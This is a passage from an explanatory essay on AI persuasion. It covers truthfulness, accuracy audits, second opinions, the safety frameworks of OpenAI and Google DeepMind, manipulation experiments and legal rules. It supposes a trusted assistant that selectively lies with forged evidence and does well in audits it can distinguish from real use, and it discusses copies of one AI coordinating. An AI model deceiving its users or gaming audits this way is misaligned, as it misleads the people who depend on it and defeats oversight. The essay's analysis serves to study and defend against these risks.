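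True claims can also mislead. An AI could report every shop that lost customers after a congestion charge and omit those that gained them. The 2023 paper distinguishes between narrow and broad truthfulness. Narrow truthfulness means avoiding statements the system could have recognized as probably false, while broad truthfulness also rules out misleading people with true statements. The broad kind is more valuable but much harder to enforce.

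If the persuader's record matters most, fact-checking also helps by giving people the feedback that students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed to tell a bad adviser from a good one.

Limits on length and speed have better evidence. They reduced the AI's effect to that of the coached debaters, but this was still nearly 10 points, about 70 percent of its usual effect. Unlike a debater, the slower AI could also hold thousands of conversations at once. The limits would weaken a trusted assistant even less, since it needs only one sentence to tell the politician that his adviser is disloyal. They would also make an assistant worse at ordinary work, so a developer would have to find a way to recognize persuasion and limit only that.

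Identity checks would have stopped the Reddit accounts from posing as teachers and made it harder for the Burke Institute to claim famous experts. But they do nothing about a real chatbot that has earned its users' trust under its own name.

### Why an accuracy record can help and harm

Published accuracy records could give everyone the feedback that most users lack. Suppose auditors ask two assistants 1,000 questions each, and one gets 950 right and the other 700. Each assistant then makes a claim that a user had thought 10 percent likely, and gives no argument. By the Bayesian formula used earlier, she should raise her estimate to 67 percent for the more accurate assistant's claim and to 21 percent for the other's. If she had trusted them equally before, seeing the records would correct a serious mistake.

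Suppose the accurate assistant's owner has a stake in this claim, and the assistant would make it whether or not it was true. Its endorsement is then no evidence for the claim, and the user should still consider the claim 10 percent likely. Because she relies on the published record, she is 57 points too confident, compared with 11 points if the less accurate assistant did the same. An assistant's owner can do more damage by abusing a better record, so a selectively honest adviser has a reason to do well in the audit.

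Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing accuracy separately for each subject, so that people don't treat a high score on tax as evidence of good political advice. They should also report whether the errors tend to favour one side. If an assistant makes 50 political mistakes and 40 of them favour the same party, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if the assistant is highly accurate overall.

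Auditors could also draw questions from real conversations, with users' permission, so that the assistant can't easily distinguish an audit from ordinary use. If it lies once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one lie, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The auditors would still have to recognize the lie. A random sample would almost certainly miss a single lie told to one politician.

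*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* proposes that outside researchers test whether models seek the truth, and that they publicize any lies widely enough for governments to notice. The results would be more useful if the researchers reported lies separately from honest mistakes, since an overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

### When a second opinion is independent

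Suppose an assistant that has answered 19 out of 20 questions correctly raises the politician's estimate of the probability that his adviser is disloyal from 10 percent to 53 percent. If an equally reliable and independent AI then concludes that the adviser is loyal, the estimate should return to 10 percent.

But the second AI might be a copy of the first under another brand, or might rely on the same forged report. If it agrees for either reason, the politician has learned nothing new and should stay at 53 percent. If he mistakes its agreement for independent confirmation, he will go to 92 percent and be worse off than if he had not asked for a second opinion.

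An independent second opinion would have to come from an AI with a different developer and separate access to the original evidence. The essay also recommends that governments avoid large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate. A politician who trusts his assistant sees little reason to seek a second opinion, so governments could require one before officials act on an AI's advice in important decisions, such as dismissing a colleague.

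A second opinion is also the best protection against selective evidence, because it can include the shops that gained customers. A fact-checker who examined only the first assistant's claims would have no reason to mention them.

### How developers test for persuasion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion quite differently in their safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will test for severe risks and respond to them.

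OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, which was one of four risks tracked in the first, beta version. To be tracked now, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It says that persuasion does not meet these criteria, and instead handles the risk by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating influence operations.

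Critics objected to the change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argues that OpenAI should still do its part. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The position may change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, though because of cyber risks.

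OpenAI's criteria fit poorly with influence that grows through months of good advice. Such influence could still do harm by changing many decisions, even if it caused no immediate disaster and the damage were hard to add up.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements, does cover the subject. It lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The other three have tiers that describe increasingly dangerous abilities, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better way to address this risk than testing it beforehand.

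One advantage of monitoring is that it can cover long-standing users, whom an assistant has only after release. But in its published investigations, OpenAI looks for people who misuse ChatGPT to influence others. A regular user who slowly comes to trust her chatbot too much would not look suspicious. To find her problem, a developer would have to study its own assistant's influence on ordinary customers and report results that might embarrass it.

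Google DeepMind has kept a critical level for manipulation in its main framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) defined the danger as a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording could cover influence built up over many conversations. The 2026 update added lower warning levels for some other risks, including weapons, but not for manipulation. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

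*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a subject such as investments or dietary supplements. Some then interacted with a model instructed to manipulate them, some with a model given no explicit instruction to do so, and some with no AI. The researchers measured how participants' views and choices changed and counted how often the model tried manipulative tactics.

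The models used the most manipulative tactics when explicitly told to, and were least effective on health. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so a reassuring result on supplements is weak evidence about elections. King cautions that behaviour in these studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Google DeepMind has used the tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

### What a test on strangers can miss

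The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Like other tests in which an AI tries to persuade strangers, these experiments can't detect influence that depends on a track record the AI has not yet built.

Such a test could rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A moves strangers by 10 points and model B moves them by 6, but B gives much more accurate advice. After three months of use, A still moves its users by 10 points, but B moves its users by 14. A developer who tested the models only on strangers would release B as the safer model.

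Those numbers are invented, but the real gap could be large. Among the confident students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a visible perfect record raised the model's success rate from 38 to 67 percent. A test on people who didn't know its record would have measured only the lower rate.

A case at Google shows how a developer can fail to notice its model's influence on people. In 2022 the company asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with it, he became convinced that the model was sentient, and later said so publicly. Google had not intended this, and nobody was testing for it. A single case can't show whether the length of the contact mattered, or whether Lemoine was unusually open to the idea.

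Developers could cheaply improve their tests by running each one in two versions, one with participants who have no experience with the model and one with participants who first watch it answer several questions correctly. The difference in results would show how much a good record adds to the model's influence, at least within one sitting. A model whose influence was much greater in the second version would be a good candidate for a longer study after release.

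### Legal rules

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's definition of manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that distort public opinion. This definition fits the content and reach answers well because it concerns people who use a model against the public. It fits the record answer less well because an assistant can mislead its own users without any campaign.

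The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required AI systems to identify themselves to the people they talk to. According to the 2023 paper, this disclosure would probably reduce some problems, but AI could still persuade people who knew what it was. Later experiments with labels have largely confirmed the second point.

A trusted assistant could exploit a gap in American advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rules against deceptive advertising, doesn't evaluate vague boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers know not to take them seriously. But someone who has had a year of good advice from her assistant might take the same boast from it as an honest recommendation. An exemption designed for boasts from strangers would then also cover the speaker with the most influence over her.

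Courts could also hold companies liable when their AI deceives people, which would give developers a strong reason to make it truthful. The paper found no major case of this kind that had succeeded as of 2023. Users would also have to discover the deception before they could sue.

A complete ban on persuasive AI would be almost impossible to write, because nearly anything an AI does might change someone's mind. Governments could instead allow only a few trusted companies or agencies to run powerful systems. If persuasion depends mostly on the message, this might keep persuasive models away from criminals, provided that no equally good open model existed. If it depends mostly on the persuader's apparent success, the restriction would push everyone towards the same few assistants and concentrate power further.

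### What too much suspicion would cost

The methods that make AI persuasion dangerous also make it useful. Chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by supplying facts, and limiting the number of facts they can give would probably make them less effective. King distinguishes such rational persuasion, which uses evidence to help people act in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. The distinction is sensible, but the politician's AI would be hard to classify because it offers forged evidence in a calm and helpful tone.

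Whether AI leaves voters better informed also depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time could improve on a misleading leaflet but not on a good newspaper. People may also be unable to absorb many claims in quick succession, even if the claims are accurate.

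Relying on a good adviser saves people from mistakes. Suppose the regular user would answer 70 out of 100 household questions correctly on her own, and her assistant gets 95 right. If a general warning about AI made her ignore half of the assistant's advice at random, she would get about 82 right, and the extra mistakes might include a missed tax deadline or a dangerous boiler. A warning only about politics would still make her more careful about the congestion charge, without making her ignore the household advice.
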